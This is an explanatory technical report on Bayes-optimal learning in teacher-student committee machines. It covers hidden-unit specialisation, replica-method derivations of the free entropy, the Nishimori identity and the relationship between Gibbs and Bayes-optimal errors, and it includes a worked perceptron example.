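# Bayes-Optimal Learning in Committee Machines: Hidden-Unit Specialisation and Gradient-Based Training

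## Committee machines, teacher and student networks, and specialisation

A committee machine is a neural network with a single layer of hidden units, whose outputs it adds up to reach an answer, roughly as a committee counts votes. Statistical physicists have analysed simple neural networks since the 1980s, and in the 1990s many of them turned to committee machines with a few hidden units. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) review this history in *Neural networks*. These machines are small enough for theorists to solve in the limit of very large inputs, but unlike a single neuron, they can be used to study when hidden units start to learn different things. With few examples, the best possible learner treats all its hidden units alike. Past a critical number of examples, each unit can take on a role of its own, a change physicists call specialisation.

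### The networks

The building block is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total:

$$y=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x).$$

The inputs for which the total is zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to the weight vector $w$. The perceptron outputs +1 on one side of this boundary and −1 on the other. This makes it a linear classifier, which can divide the input space only with a single flat boundary.

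A fully connected committee machine feeds the same input to $K$ perceptrons and outputs the majority vote:

$$y=\operatorname{sign}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(w_l\cdot x)\Big].$$

All votes count equally, so the only adjustable numbers are the $Kd$ weights of the first layer. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) describe this in *The committee machine* as possibly the simplest two-layer network. When $K$ is even, the vote can tie. They set sign(0) = 0, so the label from their committee of two is +1 or −1 when the units agree and 0 when they disagree.

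In a soft committee machine the hidden units give graded responses instead of votes, and the output is the sum itself, with no final sign:

$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} g\Big(\frac{w_l\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The activation function $g$ is often a smooth S-shaped curve. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) instead uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is zero for negative arguments and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a kink at zero, so "soft" here means graded rather than strictly smooth. With either choice, the labels are real numbers and the task is regression. Many recent papers also multiply each unit's response by a readout weight $v_l$, so that some units affect the output more than others.

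A committee machine can also be a tree, in which each hidden unit reads a separate block of $d/K$ inputs. Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) study this version in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*. A tree committee has only $d$ weights in total and is easier to analyse. But units in two trees correspond when they read the same block of inputs, so the matching problem central to specialisation doesn't arise. From here on, "committee machine" means the fully connected version unless described as a tree.

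In this report, a "committee machine" is a single network whose hidden units learn together from one set of labels. In machine learning, the term can also mean an ensemble, a method that combines the answers of several predictors, as boosting does.

### Teacher and student

To measure how well a network can learn, one needs a task with a known answer. Physicists let a second network, the teacher, define the task, an approach that goes back to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida in 1989. The theorist draws the teacher's weights at random from a distribution $P_0$, usually as independent Gaussian numbers or independent values of ±1, and then draws $n$ inputs, each consisting of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher computes a label for each input, sometimes with added noise. A learner, the student, receives the inputs and the labels.

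In the Bayes-optimal setting described by Nguyen and Barbier (2026) in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, the student knows the activation function, the distribution of the teacher's weights, the noise level and the readout weights, but not the values of the first-layer weights. Knowing the readout weights hardly matters in a wide network, because there are only $K$ of them against $Kd$ first-layer weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, argue that to leading order the optimal error is the same whether the student is given the readout weights or must learn them.

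Everything the data reveal about the teacher is in the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the dataset $D$:

$$P(w\mid D)=\frac{1}{Z(D)}\,P_0(w)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}P_{\text{out}}(y_\mu\mid w,x_\mu).$$

$P_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives the label $y_\mu$ to the input $x_\mu$, and $Z(D)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a sign committee without noise, each factor $P_{\text{out}}$ is either 1 or 0. The posterior is then the prior $P_0$ restricted to the weights that label every example correctly, and $Z(D)$ is the fraction of the prior probability on those weights, which shrinks a little with each new example.

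There are two natural ways to turn the posterior into predictions. The Bayes-optimal learner averages the outputs of all the networks in the posterior, each with its proper probability, and no other use of the data gives a lower mean squared error. The Gibbs learner draws a single network at random from the posterior and uses that one. In symbols, if $f_w(x)$ is the output of the network with weights $w$ and angle brackets denote an average over the posterior, then

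$$\varepsilon^{\text{Bayes}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big(\langle f_w(x)\rangle-f_{w^*}(x)\big)^2,\qquad \varepsilon^{\text{Gibbs}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\big\langle (f_w(x)-f_{w^*}(x))^2\big\rangle,$$

where $w^*$ stands for the teacher's weights and $x$ for a new input. (The factor ½ is a convention that some papers leave out.)

The second error is exactly twice the first. Given the data, the teacher's weights follow the posterior distribution, so the teacher and the Gibbs student are two independent draws from it. Suppose the outputs at a new input have variance $V$ over the posterior. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average $2V$, while the squared difference between one draw and the mean is on average $V$. Aubin and colleagues derive the factor of two in this way from what physicists call the Nishimori identity, which formally states that the teacher and a posterior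 draw are interchangeable. The theory uses this identity throughout, but it fails if the student assumes the wrong distribution for the teacher.

The exact factor holds for squared error. When the error is instead the number of wrong ±1 labels, the best prediction is the majority vote of the posterior, and the Gibbs learner makes between one and two times as many mistakes as that vote. Terminology also varies. The textbook *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (Dawid, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) defines a "Bayes error" that averages the error over posterior draws, which is called the Gibbs error here.

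### Which unit is which

Swapping two hidden units of a committee machine, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. Because of this permutation symmetry, a committee of $K$ units has $K!$ equivalent arrangements that fit any dataset equally well.

To compare student and teacher one computes the overlap of every teacher unit $l$ with every student unit $l'$:

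$$q_{ll'}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}w^*_{il}\,w_{il'}.$$

For weights of unit variance this is 1 when the two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two unrelated random vectors in 10,000 dimensions have an overlap of around 0.01 in size, which is zero for practical purposes. With $K=2$ the overlaps form a two-by-two matrix, and it can look like either of these (the numbers are only for illustration):

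$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05\\0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left is unspecialised. Its overlaps are well above zero, but each student unit resembles both teacher units equally, so the student has learned the sum of the teacher's two weight vectors and nothing about how they differ. The matrix on the right is specialised, with the first student unit close to the first teacher unit and the second close to the second. A matrix with the 0.9s off the diagonal would describe the same solution with the student's units in the other order.

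Aubin and colleagues write the diagonal entries as $q_d+q_a/K$ and the others as $q_a/K$, so that $q_d$ alone measures specialisation. The value of $q_d$ is 0 on the left and 0.85 on the right. Since $q_a$ cannot exceed 1, an unspecialised student has overlaps of at most $1/K$ with the teacher's units. In a large committee, all its overlaps are therefore tiny, even when it has learned the sum almost perfectly.

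An unspecialised committee of two units is equivalent to a single perceptron. The best estimates of the two weight vectors coincide, so both units always give the same output and the committee computes $\operatorname{sign}(2\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x))=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x)$. The teacher divides the input space with two hyperplanes. If its weight vectors are perpendicular, as two high-dimensional random vectors nearly are, its units disagree on half of all inputs. The correct label for those inputs is 0, which a perceptron essentially never outputs. The student needs two distinct units to reproduce this pattern, and it can learn them only if the data show that two distinct vectors generated the labels.

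Because the posterior respects the permutation symmetry, averaging a student unit's weights over the whole posterior gives the same vector for every unit, however much data there is. The transition changes the shape of the posterior. With enough data, it splits into $K!$ separate clumps, one for each arrangement of the units, and "specialised" describes the overlaps inside one clump. All the clumps make the same predictions, so nothing is lost by picking one. The theorem about overlaps in Aubin and colleagues requires side information about the teacher's weights, which can be infinitesimal and still break the symmetry between the clumps.

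Specialisation also requires a non-linear activation in the hidden units. If each hidden unit outputs $w_l\cdot x$, the network's output depends only on $\sum_l w_l\cdot x=(\sum_l w_l)\cdot x$, even with a non-linear function at the output. Any two sets of weight vectors with the same sum then define the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Aubin and colleagues show that, for a linear hidden layer with equal readout weights, the data-dependent part of the calculation involves only the sum of all the entries of the overlap matrix, and that all the entries are equal in the optimal solution.

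### How much data, and how wide a network

The number of examples matters mainly in relation to the number of unknown weights, and the natural way to compare them depends on the width of the network. Theorists work with three regimes.

| Width | Large-size limit | Unknown weights | Measure of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ fixed | $d\to\infty$ while $K$ stays at 2, 3, … | $Kd$ | $\alpha=n/d$ |
| $K$ large but far below $d$ | $K\to\infty$ with $K/d\to0$ | $Kd$ | $\tilde\alpha=n/(Kd)$ |
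| $K$ proportional to $d$ | both grow, with $K/d\to\gamma$ | $\gamma d^2$ | $\alpha_2=n/d^2$ |

The papers use the plain letter $\alpha$ for all three quantities, which are related by $\tilde\alpha=\alpha/K$ and, in the widest case, $\alpha_2=\gamma\tilde\alpha$.

Committee machines with a fixed number of hidden units $K$ need a different theory from those where $K$ grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, because the theory must track an overlap matrix with $K^2$ entries. Aubin and colleagues run simulations with $K=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, and Nguyen and Barbier with $K=100$ and $d=200$. Both networks have 20,000 first-layer weights, but the overlap matrix has 4 entries in the first and 10,000 in the second. The matrix stays small when $K$ is fixed, but it grows when $K$ grows with $d$, and the older methods then break down. In 2018 Aubin and colleagues listed this second regime as an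 open problem, challenging even for non-rigorous methods. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, give a theory for it that covers networks with one or more hidden layers.

In still wider networks, with far more hidden units than examples, the hidden weights stay effectively at their random starting values under the standard scaling. These networks therefore fit the data with a fixed set of features, and their hidden units do not specialise.

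### Order parameters, free entropy and a landscape with two valleys

A small matrix of overlaps is enough to describe a network with 20,000 weights. For Gaussian inputs, the sums $w_l\cdot x$ that reach the student's units and the corresponding sums in the teacher are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps determine their correlations. The error on new inputs therefore depends on the weights only through the overlaps, including those between units of the same network. Each overlap is also an average over $d$ coordinates, so it fluctuates less as $d$ grows, and two large datasets of the same size lead to practically the same values. Physicists call such summary numbers order parameters. The classic example is the magnetisation of a piece of iron, a single number that summarises an enormous number of atoms.

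The values that the order parameters take follow from the free entropy,

$$f=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z(D).$$

In the noiseless sign committee, $Z$ is the fraction of weight settings consistent with the data, and $f$ measures this fraction on a logarithmic scale. One can also group these settings by their overlaps and use the replica method, described in the next section, to calculate how much of the posterior belongs to unspecialised students and how much to specialised ones. If $d=10{,}000$ and one solution has a free entropy just 0.01 higher than another, it holds about $e^{100}$ times as much of the posterior. In a large network, the solution with the highest free entropy therefore describes the optimal learner, and the other solutions contribute almost nothing to its predictions.

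We can plot the free entropy with its sign reversed against $m$, the overlap between matched units minus the overlap between unmatched ones. The unspecialised state is at $m=0$, and the posterior concentrates at the lowest minimum of the curve.

Before a continuous transition, the only minimum is at $m=0$. More data make this minimum flatter, and at the critical amount it starts to move away from zero, so specialisation grows gradually. The simplest formula with this behaviour is $am^2+bm^4$, where $b$ is positive and $a$ falls through zero as data accumulate. Afanah and Rosenow obtain an expression of this form for their ReLU committee close to its transition, although their student learns at a fixed training temperature and is not Bayes-optimal.

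In a first-order transition, a second valley opens some distance from the one at $m=0$ while that valley is still intact, with a ridge between them. At first the new valley is shallower, and the optimal learner remains unspecialised. The new valley deepens as data accumulate, and at the critical amount of data the two are equally deep. When the amount of data passes this point, the specialised valley becomes the deeper one and the optimal learner's overlaps jump to new values. Water freezes through a first-order transition, whereas iron loses its magnetism continuously when heated.

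A valley that is not the deepest is a metastable state, and a practical algorithm can get stuck in it. A student's random initial weights are almost uncorrelated with the teacher's, so it starts near $m=0$. If it improves its weights in small steps, it settles in the unspecialised valley, even after a first-order transition has made the specialised valley deeper. Random fluctuations could in principle carry it over the ridge between them, but heights in this landscape are measured per input dimension, so the waiting time grows exponentially with $d$. Aubin and colleagues find that in large sign committees the unspecialised valley persists well beyond the point where it stops being the deepest.

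Because of metastability, a student that starts at the teacher's weights will also stay in the specialised valley, even if no algorithm could have found it from a random start. Researchers use this to check their formulas. Barbier and colleagues, for example, start some simulations close to the teacher's weights to measure the best achievable error. Agreement in such a test is good evidence that the specialised solution exists and has the predicted error, but not that training would reach it.

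### The objection that real tasks have no teacher

People who train networks on photographs or text have no teacher network, so they have no distribution of teacher weights to use. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes-optimal setting requires knowledge of the teacher's model, "which is not the case in practice", and Barbier and colleagues grant that a network as the source of the data "may look artificial at first".

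The main reply is that the setting gives a lower bound on error. No learner trained on the same data, whatever its architecture or algorithm, can do better on average than the Bayes-optimal one. If a student trained by gradient descent ends up with twice the optimal error, the shortfall comes from the training method or the student's architecture, because the theory shows that the data contain enough information to do better. With photographs, nobody can tell whether an error of 5 per cent reflects too few examples or poor training. However, the bound holds only for labels from random teachers of the assumed form, and it does not give the best possible error for photographs.

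Dawid and colleagues emphasise that a known teacher also makes it possible to distinguish a student that merely fits its training data from one that has recovered the underlying rule. The overlaps show this difference unit by unit.

Barbier and colleagues add that neural networks can approximate very general classes of functions, so learning a network should be informative about learning functions in general. This seems the weakest of the replies, because the theory averages over networks with random weights. Although some network may approximate the function behind a practical task, a typical random network need not resemble that function.

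The teacher does exist in one practical case, model distillation, where engineers train a small network on the outputs of a large one whose weights they have. Nguyen and Barbier present their work as a theory of this situation. It matches only loosely, since the weights of a trained network are not independent random draws. They make their model somewhat more realistic by giving the teacher's hidden units unequal importance, with readout weights that fall off as a power law.

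## How the Bayes-optimal error is calculated

For Gaussian inputs, a student's error depends only on the overlaps of its hidden units with the teacher's and with each other. To find the Bayes-optimal error, physicists therefore calculate the typical overlaps between the teacher and a network drawn at random from the posterior. With a fixed number of hidden units $K$, these overlaps form a $K\times K$ matrix $q$, which follows from a formula for the free entropy derived with the replica method. As far as Aubin and colleagues know, Henry Schwarze was the first to derive this formula for the committee machine, in 1993.

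### The average logarithm and the replica trick

It helps to group the weights by input instead of by hidden unit. Let $w_i$ be the vector of the $K$ weights that connect input $i$ to the hidden units, and let $h_\mu$ be the vector of the $K$ sums that example $\mu$ produces there:

$$h_\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_{\mu i}\,w_i.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt d$ keeps these sums, called activations below, of order one. The posterior is then

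$$P(w\mid D)=\frac{1}{Z(D)}\prod_{i=1}^{d}P_0(w_i)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}P_{\text{out}}(y_\mu\mid h_\mu),$$

with one factor for each input and one for each example. The constant $Z(D)$ is the integral of the two products over all weights. It equals the probability (or probability density) that a teacher drawn from the prior gives exactly these labels to these inputs, so $-\mathbb E\ln Z$ is the entropy of the labels. For noiseless ±1 labels this is also the amount of information that the labels carry about the teacher.

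The theory uses the average of $\ln Z$ because the average of $Z$ can come almost entirely from rare datasets. For example, suppose $Z=e^{-2d}$ for nearly all datasets but $Z=1$ for a fraction $e^{-d}$ of them. Then $\mathbb E Z\approx e^{-d}$, a value that no dataset has. Each example multiplies $Z by some factor, so $\ln Z$ is a sum of $n$ contributions, and $\frac1d\ln Z$ is nearly the same for almost all large datasets.

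Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, but averaging a whole-number power is much easier. The replica trick connects the two. For small $p$, $Z^p\approx1+p\ln Z$, which suggests

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{p\to0^+}\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{1}{pd}\ln\mathbb E Z^p.$$

When $p$ is a whole number, $Z^p$ is a product of $p$ identical integrals, which is the same as a single integral over $p$ copies of the student, called replicas, that all see the same dataset. The theorist calculates $\mathbb EZ^p$ for $p=1,2,3,\dots$, assumes that the expression also holds for fractional $p$, and lets $p$ go to zero. Neither this extension nor the order of the two limits has a general justification, so the result is a conjecture until someone proves it another way.

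### From $Kd$ weights to a $K\times K$ matrix

The average over datasets includes an average over the teacher that produced the labels. In $\mathbb EZ^p$ the teacher's weights appear in exactly the same way as those of each student, with a factor $P_0$ for the weights and a factor $P_{\text{out}}$ for each label. We can therefore call the teacher copy 0 and write

$$\mathbb E Z^p=\mathbb E_X\int dy\prod_{a=0}^{p}\left[\int dw^a\,P_0(w^a)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}P_{\text{out}}(y_\mu\mid h^a_\mu)\right].$$

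For given weights, the activations of all the copies are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances are the overlaps:

$$\mathbb E\big[h^a_{\mu l}\,h^b_{\mu l'}\big]=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}w^a_{il}\,w^b_{il'}\equiv Q^{ab}_{ll'}.$$

After averaging over the $nd$ random input values, the expression thus depends on the weights only through $Q$. Each of the $n$ examples contributes the same factor $J(Q)$, so their product is $J(Q)^n$.

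It remains to work out how much of the prior probability belongs to copies with a given set of overlaps. Because the inputs $i=1,\dots,d$ contribute independently, this amount has the form $e^{d\,s(Q)}$, and

$$\mathbb EZ^p\approx\int dQ\;e^{d\,[\,s(Q)+\alpha\ln J(Q)\,]}.$$

For large $d$ the largest exponent dominates the integral, so one can optimise over $Q$ instead of integrating. To compute $s(Q)$, one introduces an auxiliary variable for each overlap, which acts like a Lagrange multiplier and fixes the overlap's value. In networks whose width grows with $d$, the overlap matrices become too large for this step, and Barbier and colleagues obtain a formula that contains an integral over large matrices.

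$Q$ still has $(p+1)K$ rows, and $p$ must go to zero. Theorists therefore assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of different copies has the same overlap matrix $q$ and every copy has the same overlap matrix $\rho$ with itself. The calculation fixes $\rho=\mathbb E[w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}]$, the second moment of the prior, which is the identity matrix for independent weights of unit variance. Under this assumption, the integrals for $s$ and $J$ take the form $\int A^{p+1}$, where $A$ does not depend on $p$. This form is also defined for fractional $p$, and its derivative at $p=0$ is $\int A\ln A$. The factor $A$ comes from the teacher and weights each possible observation by its probability, while the logarithm comes from the students.

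### The formula and its two small inference problems

The result is the replica formula for the free entropy. In the notation of Aubin and colleagues it reads

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z=\sup_{r}\,\inf_{q}\,f(q,r),\qquad f(q,r)=\psi(r)+\alpha\,\Psi(q;\rho)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(rq).$$

Both $q$ and $r$ are symmetric $K\times K$ matrices. The matrix $r$ is what remains of the auxiliary variables, and $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are free entropies of inference problems with only $K$ unknowns.

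In the problem behind $\psi$, someone draws the $K$ weights $w_0$ of a single input from the prior and reveals them with Gaussian noise $z_0$ of unit variance:

$$y_0=r^{1/2}w_0+z_0.$$

The task is to guess $w_0$. When $r=0$ the observation is pure noise, and a larger $r$ makes it more accurate. As far as one input's weights are concerned, the whole dataset is worth exactly as much as one such observation. Leaving out factors that do not depend on the guess,

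$$\psi(r)=\mathbb E\ln\int dw\,P_0(w)\,\exp\!\big(y_0^{\mathsf T}r^{1/2}w-\tfrac12w^{\mathsf T}rw\big).$$

The problem behind $\Psi$ concerns a single example. A student whose overlap with the teacher is $q$ can partly predict the teacher's $K$ activations. The predictable part is $q^{1/2}V$, where $V$ is a known standard Gaussian vector, and the rest is $(\rho-q)^{1/2}U$, where $U$ is an unknown one. The student sees a label drawn from $P_{\text{out}}(\,\cdot\mid q^{1/2}V+(\rho-q)^{1/2}U)$ and must guess $U$. The free entropy of this problem is

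$$\Psi(q;\rho)=\mathbb E\ln\int\mathcal Du\;P_{\text{out}}\big(y\mid q^{1/2}V+(\rho-q)^{1/2}u\big),$$

where $\mathcal Du$ is the standard Gaussian measure. This is minus the entropy of the label for someone who knows $V$. For balanced, noiseless ±1 labels, $\Psi$ rises from $-\ln2$ at $q=0$, where the label is a coin toss, to 0 at $q=\rho$, where it is certain. It is multiplied by $\alpha$ because there are $\alpha$ examples per input dimension.

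The last term, $-\frac12\operatorname{Tr}(rq)$, ties the two problems together. Setting the derivatives of $f$ with respect to $r$ and $q$ to zero gives

$$q=2\nabla\psi(r),\qquad r=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q;\rho).$$

The left equation gives the overlap that a student reaches if it observes each input's weights with accuracy $r$. The right equation gives the accuracy that $\alpha$ examples per dimension provide to a student that already has overlap $q$. A solution is a pair $(q, r)$ that satisfies both equations. One can search for a solution by guessing $q$, computing $r$, using it to compute a new $q$, and repeating. Approximate message passing has the same fixed points.

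The equations sometimes have several solutions, such as an unspecialised and a specialised one. For fixed $r$, $f$ is convex in $q$, so the inner minimisation over $q$ is straightforward and leaves a function of $r$ alone. Of these solutions, the one at which this function is highest describes the optimal learner.

Gaussian weights of unit variance make the formula more transparent, because one can then calculate $\psi$ by hand and eliminate $r$. The free entropy becomes the maximum over $q$ of

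$$f(q)=\alpha\,\Psi(q)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}q+\tfrac12\ln\det(I-q).$$

The first term increases with $q$, because a student closer to the teacher predicts the labels better. The other two terms together fall from zero towards $-\infty$ as $q$ grows, because fewer weight settings lie that close to the teacher. The optimal overlap balances these two effects and grows with the amount of data.

A symmetric $K\times K$ matrix has $K(K+1)/2$ independent entries, and $\Psi$ involves integrals over $K$ dimensions. Theorists usually reduce the number of unknowns by looking only for matrices with equal diagonal entries $q_d+q_a/K$ and equal off-diagonal entries $q_a/K$. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, who use this form for wide committees, point out that it is an unproven assumption. For $K=2$, Aubin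 and colleagues looked for solutions with unequal diagonal entries and found none. In this form the last two terms of $f(q)$ become

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\big[q_d+\ln(1-q_d)\big]+\frac12\big[q_a+q_d+\ln(1-q_a-q_d)\big].$$

An unspecialised student has $q_d=0$, so its only penalty is the second bracket, which comes from learning the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. A specialised student has an additional penalty for learning the $K-1$ directions that distinguish the units from one another. Specialisation is therefore optimal only if the differences between units improve the prediction of the labels enough to outweigh this additional penalty.

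### The Nishimori identity and replica symmetry

In the replica calculation the teacher appeared as one more copy of the student. The Nishimori identity, the source of the factor of two between the Gibbs and Bayes-optimal errors, makes the same point exactly, for networks of any size. Draw $k$ networks $w^{1},\dots,w^{k}$ independently from the posterior and let $g$ be any bounded continuous function of the networks and the data. Then

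$$\mathbb E\big\langle g(D,w^{1},\dots,w^{k})\big\rangle=\mathbb E\big\langle g(D,w^{1},\dots,w^{k-1},w^*)\big\rangle.$$

The proof is that drawing a teacher from the prior and then generating the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then a teacher from the posterior.

It follows that a student's overlap with the teacher has the same average as the overlap between two students, so one matrix $q$ is enough. Gabrié and colleagues describe the general calculation for a perceptron, in which the overlaps between students and the overlaps with the teacher are separate order parameters. The identity also implies that $q$ is the average of $\langle w_i\rangle\langle w_i\rangle^{\mathsf T}$, where $\langle w_i\rangle$ is the posterior mean. The covariance of the error in estimating the weights by their posterior mean is then $\rho-q$.

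Replica symmetry requires the overlap between two posterior draws to take a single value for a given dataset. This fails in spin glasses, the disordered magnets for which physicists developed the replica method, but it holds for a Bayes-optimal student, apart from the effect of swapping units. To see roughly why, suppose the student also receives a very noisy observation of the teacher's weights, with strength $\epsilon$. By the Nishimori identity, the slope of the free entropy as a function of $\epsilon$ depends only on the average overlap, so it stays within fixed bounds. The slope changes at a rate proportional to $d$ times the variance of the overlap. If this variance stayed above zero over a range of $\epsilon$, the slope would leave its bounds when $d$ is large. The overlap must therefore settle on a single value for almost every $\epsilon$, including values arbitrarily close to zero.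 The extra observation also selects one of the $K!$ equivalent arrangements of the units.

### From the overlap to the error

Let $\varphi(h)$ be the network's output when the hidden activations are $h$. For a new input, the teacher's activations $h^*$ and those of a posterior draw, $h$, are jointly Gaussian. Each has covariance $\rho$, and the covariance between them is $q$. Two averages then determine the error:

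$$A=\mathbb E\big[\varphi(h^*)^2\big],\qquad B(q)=\mathbb E\big[\varphi(h)\,\varphi(h^*)\big].$$

Expanding the square in the definition of the Gibbs error gives

$$\varepsilon^{\text{Gibbs}}=\tfrac12\,(A+A-2B)=A-B,$$

because a posterior draw has the same mean squared output as the teacher. The Bayes-optimal error is half of this:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{Bayes}}=\tfrac12\,(A-B).$$

For labels of ±1, error usually means the fraction of inputs misclassified. A wrong ±1 prediction has a squared difference of 4 from the label, so with the factor ½ the Gibbs error is twice the fraction of inputs that a posterior draw misclassifies. The Gibbs error is also twice $\varepsilon^{\text{Bayes}}$, as noted above, so $\varepsilon^{\text{Bayes}}$, half the mean squared error of the posterior mean, equals the misclassification rate of the Gibbs learner. This differs from the lowest achievable misclassification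 rate, which the majority vote of the posterior achieves.

If the posterior mean of the output for some input is $m=0.6$, then 80 per cent of the posterior mass is on +1 and 20 per cent is on −1. The teacher's label is +1 with probability 0.8, so the majority vote is wrong with probability $(1-|m|)/2=0.2$. A single posterior draw disagrees with the teacher with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$, or in general $(1-m^2)/2$. Predicting $m$ itself gives a mean squared error of $1-m^2=0.64$, which is twice the single draw's error probability.

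The "Bayes-optimal" errors that Aubin and colleagues report for sign committees are half the mean squared error. For large committees with ±1 outputs, we can therefore read them as Gibbs misclassification rates, and the majority vote has a lower misclassification rate. For $K=2$, the output can also be 0, so the reported error is not a misclassification rate. A student without data then predicts 0 everywhere and has an error of $\frac12\times\frac12=\frac14$, since the teacher's output is ±1 for half of all inputs.

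### A single unit as an example

With $K=1$ the committee is a perceptron, $q$ and $r$ are ordinary numbers, and one can follow the whole calculation. Take Gaussian weights of unit variance and noiseless labels $y=\operatorname{sign}(h)$. Let $H(x)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds $x$. The two functions are then

$$\psi(r)=\tfrac12\big[r-\ln(1+r)\big],\qquad \Psi(q)=2\int\mathcal Dv\;H(sv)\ln H(sv),\quad s=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

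Differentiating them gives the fixed-point equations

$$q=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-q}}\int\mathcal Dt\;\frac{e^{-qt^2/2}}{H(\sqrt q\,t)}.$$

Suppose there is one example per weight, so $\alpha=1$, and the iteration starts from complete ignorance, $q=0$. The integral is then 2, which gives $r=2/\pi\approx0.64$ and $q\approx0.39$. Repeating the two steps gives $q\approx0.46$ and then 0.48, and the sequence converges to about 0.49.

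The outputs of teacher and student disagree when the new input falls between their two flat boundaries. This has probability $\arccos(q)/\pi$, since $q$ is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The majority vote of the posterior is the sign of $\langle w\rangle\cdot x$. The vector $\langle w\rangle$ has overlap $q$ with the teacher and squared length $qd$, so the cosine of its angle with the teacher is $q/\sqrt q=\sqrt q$. These facts give every error measure from the same overlap:

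| Error measure | Formula for $K=1$ | Value at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half mean squared error, posterior draw | $2\arccos(q)/\pi$ | 0.68 |
| Half mean squared error, posterior mean | $\arccos(q)/\pi$ | 0.34 |
| Misclassification rate, posterior draw | $\arccos(q)/\pi$ | 0.34 |
| Misclassification rate, majority vote | $\arccos(\sqrt q)/\pi$ | 0.25 |

For small $\alpha$ the overlap is about $2\alpha/\pi$, so the perceptron begins to learn with the first examples. For large $\alpha$ the misclassification rate of a posterior draw falls as about $0.62/\alpha$ and that of the majority vote as about $0.44/\alpha$. The overlap changes smoothly with $\alpha$ over the whole range, and there is no specialisation with only one unit.

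### What mathematicians have proved

The replica formula is a theorem for the perceptron. Gabrié and colleagues credit the proof to a 2018 paper by Jean Barbier and co-workers. Aubin and colleagues extend it to any fixed $K$, but their proof depends on an inequality they do not prove.

They use adaptive interpolation, a technique that Barbier and Nicolas Macris introduced in *The adaptive interpolation method* (2017). The proof avoids replicas altogether. It connects the real learning problem to a set of independent small problems through a continuous family of intermediate ones, labelled by a time $t$ between 0 and 1. At time $t$, the activations that produce a label are

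$$\sqrt{1-t}\;h_\mu+\sqrt{R_2(t)}\;V_\mu+\sqrt{t\rho-R_2(t)}\;U_\mu,$$

where the student knows $V_\mu$ but not $U_\mu$. The student also receives a noisy observation of each input's weights with accuracy $R_1(t)$. At $t=0$ this is the original problem. At $t=1$ the inputs no longer influence the labels, and what remains is $d$ separate copies of the problem behind $\psi$ and $n$ separate copies of the problem behind $\Psi$.

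The free entropy at $t=0$ is the free entropy at $t=1$ minus the total change along the path between them. The rate of change contains one awkward term, proportional to the difference between the actual overlap and a freely chosen matrix $q(t)$. The method is "adaptive" because it sets $q(t)$ equal to the average overlap at each moment by solving a differential equation. Since the overlap concentrates around its average, the awkward term then vanishes as $d$ grows. Keeping the accuracy $r$ constant along the path shows that the free entropy is at least as large as the replica formula. Letting $r$ follow the rule $r=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q)$ instead, and using the convexity of $\psi$ and $\Psi$, shows that it is at most as large.

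The theorem assumes that the prior has bounded support, that the function $\varphi$ is bounded and twice continuously differentiable with bounded derivatives, and that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The labels also contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. These conditions exclude Gaussian weights and the sign function, but Aubin and colleagues explain that standard approximation arguments extend the result to both. The same arguments cover independent non-Gaussian inputs with mean zero, unit variance and a finite third moment. For discrete outputs, such as those of a sign committee, one can let the noise go to zero.

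The proof needs the unproved inequality to use the concentration of the overlap along the whole path. It establishes concentration only on average over small random perturbations of the path's starting point. This average helps later on the path only if the differential equation does not shrink the volume of the perturbations. The volume cannot shrink if a certain sum of derivatives is never negative. Aubin and colleagues prove this for one part of the sum and assume it for the other. The assumed part measures how each entry of the average overlap matrix responds when the student receives more information about the corresponding entry of the activations' covariance. For $K=1$ this part cannot be negative, because extra information cannot reduce the overlap. For larger $K$, extra information still cannot make the overlap matrix smaller in the usual ordering of symmetric matrices, but that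 does not guarantee that the sum is nonnegative.

Aubin and colleagues published the theorem without this assumption in the NeurIPS 2018 proceedings. They added it in their revised long version, along with the words "under a technical assumption" in the abstract.

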